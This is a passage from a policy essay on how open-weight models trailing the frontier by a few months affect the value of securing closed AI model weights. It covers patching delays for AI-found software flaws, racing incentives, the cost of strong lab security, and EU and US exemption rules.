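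A buffer can be longer than the lag, because it starts when people can clearly foresee the capability, which may be before any model has it. Toner thought the buffer for AI help in making known pathogens had already begun, because developers' own tests showed that models were close to providing it. Better forecasting would make a buffer start earlier, and holding back open-weight releases would make it end later. Toner favours both, and calls the present delay between closed models and open equivalents valuable. A theft ends the buffer early but doesn't undo any preparation that people began because of a forecast.

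AISI uses "preparation time" for a similar period, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before similar abilities become available without safeguards. Open-weight models lag by 4 to 7 months in hacking, and AISI calls this window short. It points to advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre that organisations should improve their basic security and use AI in their defences.

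Some writers would put nearly all the effort into preparing for AI's spread and little into delaying it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI risks require extraordinary government intervention?* argues that attempts to stop the spread are brittle because they depend on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience distributes defences across society. The Lawfare commentary similarly recommends that governments concentrate on securing their own and private companies' systems. This is a good argument against relying on weight security alone but a weaker one against having it, since building defences takes time and a theft shortens the time available. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024), an earlier statement of the idea, describes adaptation as a complement to measures that change what AI can do or who can use it.

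The months are worth less if nobody uses them. Glasswing is some evidence that large software companies will prepare for disasters in advance, despite Scott Alexander's pessimism about such preparation in Astral Codex Ten. These companies had a clear warning, free access to the model and an obvious interest in fixing their own products, while a small water company has only the warning.

### How long repairs take

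Defenders must repair flaws as well as find them, and that is much slower. Alongside its partners' work, Anthropic used Mythos Preview to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects. By 22 May the results for serious flaws looked like this:

| Stage | High- or critical-severity flaws |
|---|---|
| Mythos Preview's own count | 6,202 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 |
| Real | 1,587 |
| Real and confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
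| Reported to the project's maintainers | 530 |
| Patched | 75 |

The last two rows include some flaws that maintainers received unchecked, at their own request. If the rest of the 6,202 flaws prove real and serious at the same rate as those already checked, the total is nearly 3,900, of which maintainers had patched about 2%.

Anthropic says this figure looks worse than it is because the reports were recent and maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it. But it accepts that the ecosystem is overloaded. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive too many poor AI-written bug reports, and some asked Anthropic to slow down.

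A serious flaw takes two weeks on average to patch once someone has reported it. By convention, researchers then wait about 45 days before they publish the details, so that users have time to install the patch. To complete this 59-day schedule before GLM-5.3's weights appeared, someone had to report a flaw to its maintainers by 30 June, less than three months after Anthropic's announcement. The 45 days are only a convention, and some users may need longer. Axios' *Anthropic's Mythos can exploit new flaws in hours* (2026) explains that security teams often have to test a patch in case it crashes their systems, and that many patches require downtime. Most attacks use known flaws that the victim has not yet patched.

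Companies that repair their own code can be much faster. Customers of Claude Security, a tool that Anthropic sells to businesses, used Claude Opus 4.7 to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks. That count includes flaws of every severity, so it is not comparable with the 75. Still, the speed suggests that the delay comes mostly from a shortage of people and the need to coordinate with outsiders.

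Publishing a patch is itself risky because it shows attackers where the flaw was. Working out the flaw from a patch used to require scarce experts. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview 18 security patches for Firefox, and the model built working attacks from eight of them. It also received 21 patches for the core of Windows, whose source code is not public, and built eight attacks that gave an ordinary user full control of the computer. Axios reports that the slowest of these took less than six hours.

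Open-weight models can now use some public security fixes to attack software that hasn't yet been updated. *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reports Epoch AI's test of one such model, GLM-5.3, on six releases of Firefox. The model had up to 48 hours for each release, and its fastest success took 12. Loading a web page was enough to let the attacker read files on the visitor's computer. Mozilla ships updates every week, so when a fix becomes public early in the week, an attacker has several days to exploit the flaw before the update ships.

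Mozilla was among those that benefited most from the head start. It fixed 271 flaws in a single release, but its browser was still vulnerable five months later. Google was also a Glasswing partner, and Ament and colleagues spent around $100,000 on computing power trying similar attacks on its Chrome browser, without success. They do not consider this strong evidence that Chrome is safe from a better model or better instructions.

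Finding and fixing old flaws is only part of the preparation, because new flaws and new patches keep appearing. Google's M-Trends report for 2026 describes attacks on two programming tools that began about 10 and 20 hours after flaws in them became public, according to the Korean news site Digital Today. The most lasting use of a head start may be to change how organisations work, for instance by keeping fixes private until they are ready to ship and delivering them faster. Such changes would help against flaws nobody has found yet.

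A few months is clearly too short to protect some systems. Toner worries that overhauling security at the operators of critical infrastructure may be extremely difficult. In biology, a government could buy masks within months, but could hardly develop and test a universal flu vaccine. Slow repairs make a head start less useful for preparation, but they also make a stolen model more useful to an attacker. If a repair takes two years, nobody can finish it during a four-month head start, and the system stays vulnerable throughout. Securing the weights would still prevent attacks in those months, though the danger would return once an equivalent open-weight model appeared.

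### The same lag when progress speeds up

A lag in months does not tell us how much better the stolen model is than a free one. If ability doubles every d months, a lag of L months separates them by a factor of

2^(L/d)

The same four-month lag can mean different gaps in ability, depending on how fast ability grows. If ability doubles every four months, a stolen closed model is twice as capable as the best open-weight model. If it doubles every two months, the stolen model is four times as capable, and if it doubles every month, 16 times. Suppose we measure ability by the length of the tasks a model can complete, and the best open-weight model can complete tasks that take a person four hours. The stolen model could then complete eight-hour tasks in the first case and 64-hour tasks in the last.

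In 2026, for example, after Mythos Preview's jump on Epoch AI's hacking index, open-weight models were probably about a year of ordinary progress behind the frontier. GLM-5.3 closed most of that gap in under five months when it came to building attacks. The lag in that skill therefore stayed within its usual range, but defenders had to prepare for about a year's progress in those few months.

Defenders' work does not automatically speed up when AI progress does. AI can write patches faster, as Claude Security's customers found, but a hospital still has to choose a time to restart its systems, and a vaccine trial has to wait for participants' immune systems to respond. Toner is not optimistic about a world where progress is so fast that several new threats arrive together within a few years. In the expression for the value protected, faster progress leaves H unchanged but raises each v, because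 the thief has a bigger advantage in each month and defenders have had less time relative to the threat.

### Spending a lead on safety

Some people value a lead mainly because the leading developer could use the time to make its own AI safe. In *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead of one to two years before superintelligence would leave a reasonable margin for this work. A lead of one to two months would leave none, because the leader would have to go as fast as possible to avoid losing. He fears that theft would reduce the longer lead to the shorter one.

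In a simple calculation, theft reduces the time the leader can spend on safety by the length of the rival's lag. Suppose the leader needs eight more months at full speed to build some very powerful system. A rival will reach the leader's present position in six months and then work half as fast, because it has fewer chips. The rival will finish after 6 + 16 = 22 months, so the leader could spend up to 14 months on safety and still finish no later. If the rival steals the leader's model today, it will finish after 16 months, and the leader will have eight months to spare, six fewer than before. If both work at the same speed, the leader has six months to spare without a theft and none after one.

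The gap between open-weight models and the frontier is a poor guide to how much time the leading developer has for safety work, though, because that company also has to stay ahead of other closed developers. AISI saw exceptional jumps in hacking ability from both Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in the same month. If Anthropic had stopped for four months because open-weight models were four months behind, OpenAI could have overtaken it. When several companies share a lead, they can use it for safety work only if they all slow down together.

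Even a developer with a clear lead might not use it to slow down for safety. Aschenbrenner calls security a tragedy of the commons, because a company that accepts a 10% slowdown to protect its secrets may lose out to competitors that do not. The same incentive applies to safety, where the slowdown could be far larger than 10%. The leader also can't be sure how far behind its rivals are, so it would probably keep part of any lead in reserve. Aschenbrenner argues that governments would have to get involved, at least in security.

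Events in 2026 provide limited evidence that developers will accept some delay. In May, Anthropic said it was withholding models of Mythos's class because no company had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse. It released Fable 5 about two and a half weeks later, with new filters. Z.ai let selected security partners work with GLM-5.3 during its two-week delay, Axios reported. Both companies delayed a release, but using a lead to make superintelligence safe would require them to slow development of the next model, which is a much greater sacrifice.

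## Who holds the protected margin, and does protecting it slow a race?

The fifth premise of the argument about public models is that costly security mainly preserves a small advantage for a few developers. In late 2026, three developers, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, were clearly ahead of every open-weight model. Meta and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, were roughly level with the best open-weight model.

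### The developers ahead of open-weight models

The three leaders have similar scores on general tests. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* ranks Anthropic's best model first on the Intelligence Index, with 65 points. In mid-November, Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) put OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second with 62, five more than its predecessor. A day later, Artificial Analysis' *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon* (2026) put Google's new model third, with 61.

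Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 46 on the current version of the index when Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced it on 27 October. If that score still holds, the best open-weight model is 15 to 19 points behind the three leaders. The gap of 11 to 12 points that EconoTimes reported in early December matches the best models of late October, not the newer ones.

The lag in months differs for each leader. Raschka measured Kimi K3.1 Pro at 93 days behind Anthropic, and any developer that reached the same score later than Anthropic has a shorter lead.

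A harder test separates the three leaders more. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) reports results on 206 tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 19.3%, Fable 5.2 scored 16.4% and Google's best model scored 10.9%. Safety filters lowered the first two scores, so their real lead over Google may be larger. *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* (Lambert, 2026) also puts OpenAI and Anthropic in a first tier, with Google and xAI in a second.

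*Patience on AI* (Patience, 2026) counts Meta among the frontier developers because of Muse Wonder, a closed model it launched in October. But on 27 October, only Anthropic and OpenAI had models above 50 points on the Intelligence Index, so Meta and SpaceXAI were at most four points ahead of Kimi K3.1 Pro. On a test of long office tasks, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 1678 Elo points, ahead of Muse Wonder at 1659 and SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 at 1638 (Artificial Analysis, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026).

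The leading group also changes quickly. In August it consisted of Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.6 was just ahead of the open-weight Kimi K3 in Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6 returns SpaceXAI to the intelligence frontier* (2026). Google had not released a full-size model for more than seven months. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that Google's new model scored 53 on the index at the end of September, level with OpenAI's best and 23 points above its predecessor. Google took first place from Anthropic on 28 October, and Anthropic had regained it by mid-November.

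Weight security can limit access only to capabilities that the best closed model has and the best open-weight model lacks, because anyone with enough hardware can already run the open-weight model.

### How security could slow a race

One claim about racing is that security gives the leader time to be careful:

1. Rivals can't steal the leader's model, so they have to reach the same level by their own work.
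2. That work takes time, during which the leader stays ahead.
3. The leader can therefore pause for up to that long without losing first place.
4. It uses the pause to make its AI safer or to negotiate with its rivals.

The third step depends on the leader knowing how far ahead it is. Good security makes this harder to judge because it hides each side's progress. A government that can't see into a rival's laboratories may speed up for fear that the rival is ahead. Some people therefore think that great powers would race less if each had access to the other's models, just as countries may feel safer when they can count each other's missiles.

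But counting missiles doesn't give a country more of them, while a stolen model is immediately useful, including for building better models. Inspections or supervised access could offer some of the same reassurance without a theft, but it would be hard to prove that the model being shown is the developer's best.

### How security could speed up a race

*Hot Take*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that securing AI labs could make things worse. The post is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can, and starts from two extremes.

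If anyone could steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so nobody would invest much in it, except perhaps a rich group that wanted to build AGI for everyone's benefit. If theft were impossible, the first company or country to reach AGI could dominate all the others, so everyone would have a huge incentive to invest and race. The real world is somewhere in between, and each improvement in security makes investing and racing more attractive because fewer actors could steal the winner's model.

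Security also makes losing worse. A country that expects to steal the winner's model can tolerate coming second, because it will soon have the model too. If it can't steal the model, it has a stronger reason to try to win. The incentive to race depends on the difference between winning and losing, and security increases that difference by making winning more valuable and losing worse.

*Hot Take* also gives evidence against the argument. If states can already steal from the leading labs, as the post says, nobody should be willing to spend heavily on AGI. Yet OpenAI raised $40 billion in one funding round. Companies also invest in models they intend to give away, which the post presents as equally puzzling. It leaves out misuse, and accepts that the case for security is much stronger for people who mainly worry about that.

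One explanation for the investment is that the most likely thieves would not reduce the investors' income. A state that steals a model for spying has no reason to sell access to it. If so, better protection against states adds little to the commercial reward for winning the race, and the argument in *Hot Take* applies mainly to governments that want a military advantage.

### What a short lag does to both claims

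Both claims depend on how many extra months of exclusive use security provides. Suppose a thief would take a new model after one month if security were weak, and rivals would match it after four months in any case. Good security then adds three months both to the time the leader can pause and to the period in which it has something its rivals lack. If rivals would match the model after two months, security adds only one month to each. A short lag therefore makes both effects small, but it doesn't help to decide whether security slows a race or speeds it up.

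Short leads may not stop developers from racing. Gemini 4 Neon was Google's fourth model in seven weeks, and SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 just over a month after Grok 4.5. These companies compete hard even though rivals often match a new model within weeks and open-weight developers match it within months. Perhaps a brief lead is worth enough by itself, or perhaps they expect a much bigger reward later.

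None of this evidence isolates the effect of security. Nobody has compared how fast developers moved, or how much they invested, before and after they secured their weights. Both claims about racing therefore rest only on plausible reasoning about incentives.

### An example with three developers

Suppose developer A finishes and releases a model on 1 January. Developer B matches it on 1 February and developer C on 1 March. An open-weight model matches it on 1 May, four months after A's release, the average lag Epoch AI found for early 2026. The table shows who has the weights of a model at this level, with and without a thief copying A's weights on 1 January.

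| Period | No theft | A state steals A's model and keeps it private | A thief publishes A's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | A | A and the state | Everyone |
| February | A and B | A, B and the state | Everyone |
| March and April | A, B and C | A, B, C and the state | Everyone |
| From May | Everyone | Everyone | Everyone |

The state gains the most from a private theft. It gets the capability four months before it could have downloaded an equivalent, and for a month it is ahead of B, one of the world's best AI companies. Ordinary users gain nothing until May, as before.

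Without a theft, B catches up after one month, so A can pause for only that long without losing its lead. After a theft, the state is level with A, and any pause could put A behind. A's security therefore protects a possible pause of one month, not four.

The three could get more time by pausing together. C is only two months ahead of the open-weight developers, who would catch up with it after two months and with A after four. They might take longer, because they learn from the leaders' new models and there would be none during the pause.

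A's security is also worth less if C's is poor. Even if A keeps the state out, the state can steal an equally good model from C on 1 March, so A's precautions delay the state by two months instead of four.

To see how theft affects the commercial incentive to race, suppose the capability earns $120 million a month. The developers who have it split the money equally, and it earns nothing once an equivalent model is free. Without a theft, A earns $120 million in January, $60 million in February, and $40 million a month in March and April, for a total of $260 million. B earns $140 million and C earns $80 million.

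If a state steals the model and keeps it private, these figures don't change. If a thief publishes the model, all three developers lose all their income from it, $480 million in total. A's security therefore protects B's and C's income as well as A's, and almost half of that total is B's and C's.

If the lag before an equivalent open-weight model arrived grew to 12 months, A would earn $580 million, B $460 million and C $400 million. Coming first would still be worth only $120 million more than coming second. But coming third would be worth five times as much as before, so more companies would have a reason to join the race. This assumes the companies split the market equally. If most customers want only the best model, a longer lag would also increase the advantage of coming first.

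The fifth premise describes the developers' side of this example fairly well, since a few companies share the income for a few months. It leaves out the state, which gains the most from a private theft, and anyone the state might use the model against.

### When a lead compounds

Both effects on racing become large if AI can do most AI research, so that each model speeds up work on the next. Suppose the leader has such a model and needs four months to build a better one. If each new model halves the time needed to build the next, the second takes two months and the third takes one, so the leader has built three new models after seven months.

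A rival reaches the leader's starting point four months later and has half the computing power, so each step takes it twice as long. Its three steps take 8, 4 and 2 months, so it finishes in month 18, and the leader's four-month lead has grown to 11 months. If the rival instead steals the leader's third new model in month seven, the lead disappears.

In this case, security protects an 11-month lead, and the leader could spend a good part of it on safety. But winning is also worth far more, because the winner has a much better model than anyone else for almost a year. This is close to the world in *Hot Take* where the winner dominates. Today's four-month lag doesn't limit either effect here, because open-weight developers would also fall further behind unless they had similar AI researchers and enough chips to run them.

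The timing of security may matter more than its strength. Suppose a rival state steals a model that can do AI research, and the leader's government secures its labs only after the theft. The rival can use the stolen model to stay close, and the leader has lost the lead that would have let it pause. Neither side can steal the other's next model, so each has a strong reason to build its own first. The same security introduced a year earlier would have kept the leader well ahead.

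This case rests on reasoning alone. Anthropic estimates that Claude Mythos Preview less than doubled the pace of progress, which is far less than the example assumes, although later models are better. Even if the assumptions are right, it is unclear which effect would be stronger. Having time to pause helps only if the leader does pause, while the bigger prize gives every competitor a reason to hurry.

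### Does security concentrate power?

Even people who want a slower race may worry that security will leave a few companies in control of the most powerful AI. Strict security could also reduce the number of those companies. Some people doubt that any private company can protect its weights from the most capable states without government help, and a government could help by merging the leading developers into a single national project. A single project would have only one set of systems to defend, but if it grew much larger than the companies it replaced, spies would have more staff and buildings to target.

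People usually reply that public models already limit the leaders' power. Patience argues that open-weight models can hold down prices without winning much of the market, because customers can always threaten to switch. In a September comparison by Mozilla, the best open-weight model cost 60% as much as the best closed one. Mozilla also gives examples of users who would rather own a model than rent one, such as a Māori-language broadcaster in New Zealand that builds its own speech models. Interconnects counted four substantial providers of closed models and far more open-weight developers.

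Competition among closed developers limits prices too. In October, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored three points below Claude Opus 5.5 on the Intelligence Index and cost about an eighth as much per task, according to Artificial Analysis. But developers can still charge a great deal for the top models. Fable 5.2 costs $26.54 per task on the same index, more than any of the 72 models Artificial Analysis compares it with.

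Open-weight developers also keep some power. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark Open in October, but Lambert notes that companies earning more than $20 million a month need a separate licence to use it in their products.

The reply is also much stronger for prices than for dangerous abilities. A company whose model can break into a rival's or a government's computers has power over them until a similar open-weight model appears months later, whatever it charges its customers. If leads compound, those months could make that power permanent.

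Weak security would not spread this power widely, though. If a state steals a model and keeps it private, one more powerful actor has it, but start-ups, universities and small countries still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent. They benefit early only if the thief publishes the model, and then criminals get it early too. A developer or government that wants to share these abilities more widely can give chosen outsiders access, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, while keeping the weights secure.

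## How much security is worth paying for when similar models are public?

Strong security hurts an AI lab most by slowing its work. In his essay, Brundage treats the direct costs, such as security staff and equipment, as the smaller burden. Restricting access to a model's weights leaves fewer employees able to help improve the model, and dividing research into compartments means fewer people see each problem. Staff already get annoyed by basic precautions such as using a company phone, and a ban on bringing electronics to the office would annoy them more.

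Thiergart doubts that AI labs could copy the methods governments use for secret programmes as they are. American security clearances take too long, and many of the labs' technical staff are not American citizens. Strictly compartmentalising information would reduce productivity too much, and engineers do not want to move to the desert to work beside a data centre. In 2025 Thiergart still considered it an open question whether a lab could keep serving a model to customers at SL5, the security level meant to stop the most capable states.

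Some of the necessary hardware also still has to be developed. Many experts want chips that keep a model's weights encrypted while the model is running, so that someone with access to the machine can't read them. Brundage wrote in early 2025 that the available versions could not handle models as large as the ones labs sell, and that nobody had tested them enough to rely on them against serious attackers.

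### When security uses up the lead

Security that slows a lab down can use up the lead it is meant to protect. If a lab is L months ahead, and security slows its work by a fraction s while its rivals keep their pace, then

months until the lead is gone = L / s

A 10% slowdown would use up a four-month lead in 40 months, and a 50% slowdown would use it up in eight. Brundage calls a 50% slowdown untenable for a company with competitors. A lab whose closest rival is one month behind would lose first place in ten months even with a 10% slowdown.

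If security slowed all closed developers equally, their ranking would not change. But open-weight developers have no weights to guard once they publish, so they would gain on the closed developers unless they also slowed down because they had less to copy from the leaders.

The slowdown also costs money. If a lab spends $10 billion a year on research and security makes that work 5% less productive, the lab loses $500 million a year. In the earlier illustration, the value of extra security for one model ranged from $0.8 million to $2.4 billion. At the high end, protecting a single model would justify the loss, but at the low end the lab would have to protect 625 models a year, which is unrealistic.

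A company may still spend too little on security, because much of the harm from a theft falls on other people. Brundage points out that the company may face no consequences if the public never hears about a break-in. He wants governments and philanthropists to fund shared research and publish secure designs that any lab can use. Countries with better controls on their nuclear weapons already help others secure theirs.

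### Cheaper protection

Some useful security measures are neither slow nor expensive. Almost nobody needs direct access to a frontier model's weights, including most researchers at the lab, because people can use a model, and even retrain it, through an interface that never gives them the file. The lab can then limit how fast data leaves the building, which makes the weights slow to steal because they take up terabytes.

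A US export rule of January 2025, which the government has since abandoned, required certain data centres to monitor how much data could leave through every route to a model's weights (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). If a route was fast enough to transmit all the weights within six months, people could use it only through a narrow, carefully reviewed interface. For a file the size of Kimi K3's, 1.56 terabytes, that threshold is about 100 kilobytes a second.

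A short lag makes this kind of limit more effective. If a thief needs six months to copy the file and an open-weight model catches up in four, the thief finishes two months after anyone could download an equally good model.

Public models also lower the security needed to deter a thief. Brundage aims to make stealing a model cost much more than building one. But a thief who expects an equally good free model can also wait for it, and so will steal only if the head start is worth more than the theft costs. If the head start is worth $100 million, the price Banerjee suggested for a stolen model, a lab needs to make the theft cost more than that. The Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme reportedly cost around $1 billion, so a lab that could be robbed only by an operation on that scale would be safe from most thieves, though not from a state that expected the stolen model to transform its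 own AI research.

### Months of lead and years of building

In May 2025 Thiergart's task force aimed to give American labs the option of SL5 within three years. She thought the work needed to take one or two, and that it had probably started about three years late. Three years is nine times as long as a four-month lag, so if open-weight releases continue, no model on a lab's servers today will still be ahead of the public ones when SL5 is ready.

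Today's models therefore can't justify building SL5, so the decision depends on the models of 2028 or 2029. At the frontier's recent pace, two more years would add 28 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, more than the 20-point gap between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Nobody knows how dangerous such models will be or how far open-weight models will trail them.

A finished security system can also stay useful for much longer than the lag. Each model is ahead for only a few months, but by the time a public model matches it, the leading developer usually has a better one. If the lag stays at four months, a system that lasts five years protects 15 consecutive leads.

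A lab that waits for clear evidence of danger before it starts building stronger security will be unprotected for much of the time that security takes to build. If SL5 takes 36 months to build and the lab starts six months before its first dangerous model, it will go 30 months without the protection it needs. An open-weight model might match that first model early in those 30 months, but a thief could also steal each of its successors.

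Brundage reaches a similar conclusion in answering an objection that was common after DeepSeek released R1, that weights can't matter much if DeepSeek could reproduce OpenAI's o1 for a few million dollars. He argues that the full cost was much higher, and that OpenAI's larger GPT-4.5 would become far more capable than DeepSeek's models once OpenAI applied reinforcement learning to it at scale. He expected American companies to have moved further ahead by the time DeepSeek could afford training runs costing hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, provided that export controls stayed in place.

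He gives a similar answer to people who think distillation makes weight security pointless. Even if DeepSeek had distilled o1, which he had not seen anyone prove, R1 still scored below OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks. He expects that in some cases an attacker will need the actual weights.

Brundage mainly argues that some weights will always be worth protecting very well. They might have cost billions of dollars, contain knowledge of very sensitive data, or do very sensitive work. The case for developing strong security therefore doesn't depend on whether a particular model deserves it, and the security has to exist before the model that needs it. Brundage values open models and would not protect every model this heavily. He imagines an adjustable system that a lab could set for more security on its most sensitive models and more convenience on the rest.

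His claim is weak for weights that were expensive to train, because a free model of the same quality would reduce the value of the stolen one however much the original cost. It is stronger for weights that involve sensitive data or sensitive work. A model trained on military secrets would still be worth guarding if better general models were free, since none of them would contain the secrets.

### The European exemption

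If public models limit what security protects, a lab should keep a model under strict security only while it is ahead of the best public one. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025), the EU's voluntary code for developers of general-purpose AI, includes a rule like this. Signatories commit to protecting their models and physical infrastructure well enough to keep the risks from theft and leaks acceptable, but a model is exempt if its capabilities are "inferior to the capabilities of at least one model" that anyone can download.

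The exemption does not cover a closed model that only equals the best public one. It also applies only to the security commitment, so a signatory must still take appropriate measures against misuse of an exempt model. For other models, the signatory decides which attackers its security should stop, based partly on what it expects its models to be able to do, and may add protection in stages as they improve. Considering expected capabilities requires a developer to look ahead to its next models, which suits the long time it takes to build security.

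The European Commission says the security chapter concerns only the small number of companies with the most advanced models. Those companies can choose another way to comply with the EU's AI Act, whose enforcement was due to begin on 2 August 2026 (Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025)).

The exemption does little for the leading developers. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each have at least one model ahead of every public one, so they need a secure system anyway. Exempting their older models saves money only if they keep those models on separate, less protected equipment. A closed developer that has fallen behind the open-weight models gains much more, because all its models may be exempt.

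### The American exemption

The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 had a similar exemption. BIS required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and would normally refuse one for countries outside a trusted group. It exempted smaller models because controls would not work on models already stored around the world and available from foreign sources. It also exempted open-weight models because it judged that their benefits outweighed their risks "for now".

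Closed models weaker than the best open-weight model were also exempt, even if they had taken more than 10^26 operations to train (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*). ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow* explains that a closed model qualified if it had taken fewer training operations than the most advanced published model would need. The threshold would therefore rise whenever someone published a model that needed more operations. If a company published a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, for example, closed models below that number would no longer need a licence.

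Companies never had to comply with the rule, which had a compliance date of 15 May 2025, because the official in charge told staff not to enforce it (Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance*). BIS planned to issue a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The exemption therefore shows how officials reasoned, but it was never tested in practice.

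### Less capable at what?

Both exemptions depend on deciding which of two models is more capable, and the answer can change with the test. The open-weight Kimi K3 beat the closed Claude Opus 4.8 on most of Moonshot's benchmarks but scored lower on CAISI's tests of building attacks on software. If the exemptions were based on general ability, Anthropic could have claimed one for Claude Opus 4.8, even though it may have been more dangerous at hacking than Kimi K3.

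The European commitment includes no test for "inferior". One safer reading is that a single public model must be better in every field where the closed model could do serious harm. A lab then could not use a public model that is good at mathematics to justify poor protection for a closed model that is good at hacking. This reading would also require more testing, and there is still too little evidence on biology to compare models confidently.

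Closed developers seeking an exemption would also have a reason to underrate their own models, and could do so by choosing tests on which the models do badly. DeepSeek's choice of tests had the opposite effect, making V4 Pro look closer to the frontier than CAISI found it to be. European regulators would have some protection against underrating, since signatories must submit their evaluation results to them.

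Counting training operations avoids arguments about tests, but it is a poor measure of capability when methods improve quickly. BIS called it a reasonable proxy and was willing to replace it with something better. By Kaplan's account, most of Anthropic's 2026 models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, so the American rule would not have controlled their weights.

### Rules that refer to other developers

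Some company policies compare a lab's precautions with those of its competitors, rather than its models with public ones. Google's framework, for instance, lets the company consider its security adequate if it matches what competitors do for similar models.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) separates what the company will do regardless of what others do from what it recommends for the whole industry. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic will at least maintain its existing safeguards, including security controls. For models that could replace scarce experts in developing new weapons of this kind, or automate AI research, it recommends industry-wide security roughly at SL4 but does not promise to reach that level alone.

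Anthropic argues that risk depends on what all developers do together. If careful developers pause and others do not, the least careful set the pace. Anthropic has therefore made some further commitments that apply only when it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic notes that earlier versions of the policy already warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers did not make similar ones.

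A similar public model is a better reason for a lab to relax its security than a competitor's weak security is. Attackers can already get the public model, but they may never steal the poorly guarded one. A lab that lowers its security to match a competitor's also gives thieves another target without giving customers or researchers any more access.

### How OpenAI justified gpt-oss

Developers can also point to existing models to justify publishing a new one. OpenAI did this with gpt-oss, the open-weight models it released in August 2025 after delaying them in July for more safety tests. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) describes how OpenAI retrained gpt-oss to perform malicious tasks, to see how much harm someone could do with it. OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss was not "substantially" more dangerous than existing models, open or closed, and published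 it.

The retraining was a sensible test, because people soon did something similar, and hundreds of versions with the safeguards removed have appeared since. The comparison with open models also has some support. Alibaba had already published a Qwen3 model that scored higher on Epoch AI's index, so keeping gpt-oss secret would not have kept that level of general ability from anyone.

The comparison with closed models is a weaker argument for release, because a developer who publishes a model gives up the filters and bans that restrict the use of an equally capable closed one.

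Özcan and colleagues object that OpenAI compared its model with a moving baseline, under its own internal rules and without outside oversight. Each release raises the baseline for the next developer. Suppose every developer is willing to release a model that is at most 5% more dangerous than the most dangerous public one. No single release would look like a large step, but public models could be 63% more dangerous than at the start after 10 releases, and 165% more dangerous after 20.

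A stricter comparison would stop developers from raising the level in this way. A developer that published only models no more dangerous than existing public ones would not raise the maximum, but others still could. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel's *Beyond the Binary* (2025) notes that one company can publish a model of a kind that another considers too dangerous to release. Under the European exemption, such a release also reduces the security that every other signatory must provide for its weaker models. The paper favors basing releases on evidence that a model is safe under current conditions, not on precedent.

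Their proposal works better for a series of releases than for a single one. When an equally dangerous model is already freely available, withholding another protects few people and denies everyone its benefits. Comparing a model with public ones is therefore a good way to judge a single release, but a government that wants to limit the total danger also needs a threshold that doesn't rise with each release.

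### Mistakes that a lab can't undo

A lab can't recover secrecy after a theft, although it can relax its security at any time. One reason BIS gave for its strict licence policy was the difficulty of stopping copies from spreading after weights leak. A thief also keeps the model permanently and can improve it with further training, the method Z.ai used to build GLM-5.3, so a stolen model that looks weaker than today's public ones might not stay weaker.

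Whether a lab should relax its security depends on how likely its comparison with public models is to be wrong. Suppose that reducing security for an older model saves $12 million a year but raises the chance of theft by ten percentage points, and that a theft would do $1 billion of damage if the model has a dangerous ability that tests missed. If the chance of such an ability is 5%, relaxing security adds $5 million in expected damage, so the saving is worth taking. If the chance is 20%, it adds $20 million, and the lab should keep the stronger security. Signatories to the European code must leave a safety margin for abilities that tests may have missed and for later improvements when they judge whether a model's risks are acceptable. Applying a similar margin to the exemption would prevent a lab from relaxing its security as soon as a public model became slightly more capable than its own.

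Even a correct comparison leaves out sabotage, which Thiergart gives as the main reason security would still matter if China caught up and published its weights. Once AI does much of the work of AI research, two evenly matched rivals have a strong incentive to damage each other's models, and even a short setback might leave one of them permanently behind. If a Chinese open-weight model took the lead, the European wording could exempt the best American closed models just when Thiergart thinks they would most need protection.

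Securely deleting the weights is a simpler way to save on security for a model that a lab no longer uses, because it leaves nothing to steal and the lab doesn't have to judge which model is better. The European commitment ends when a developer either publishes the weights or securely deletes them.
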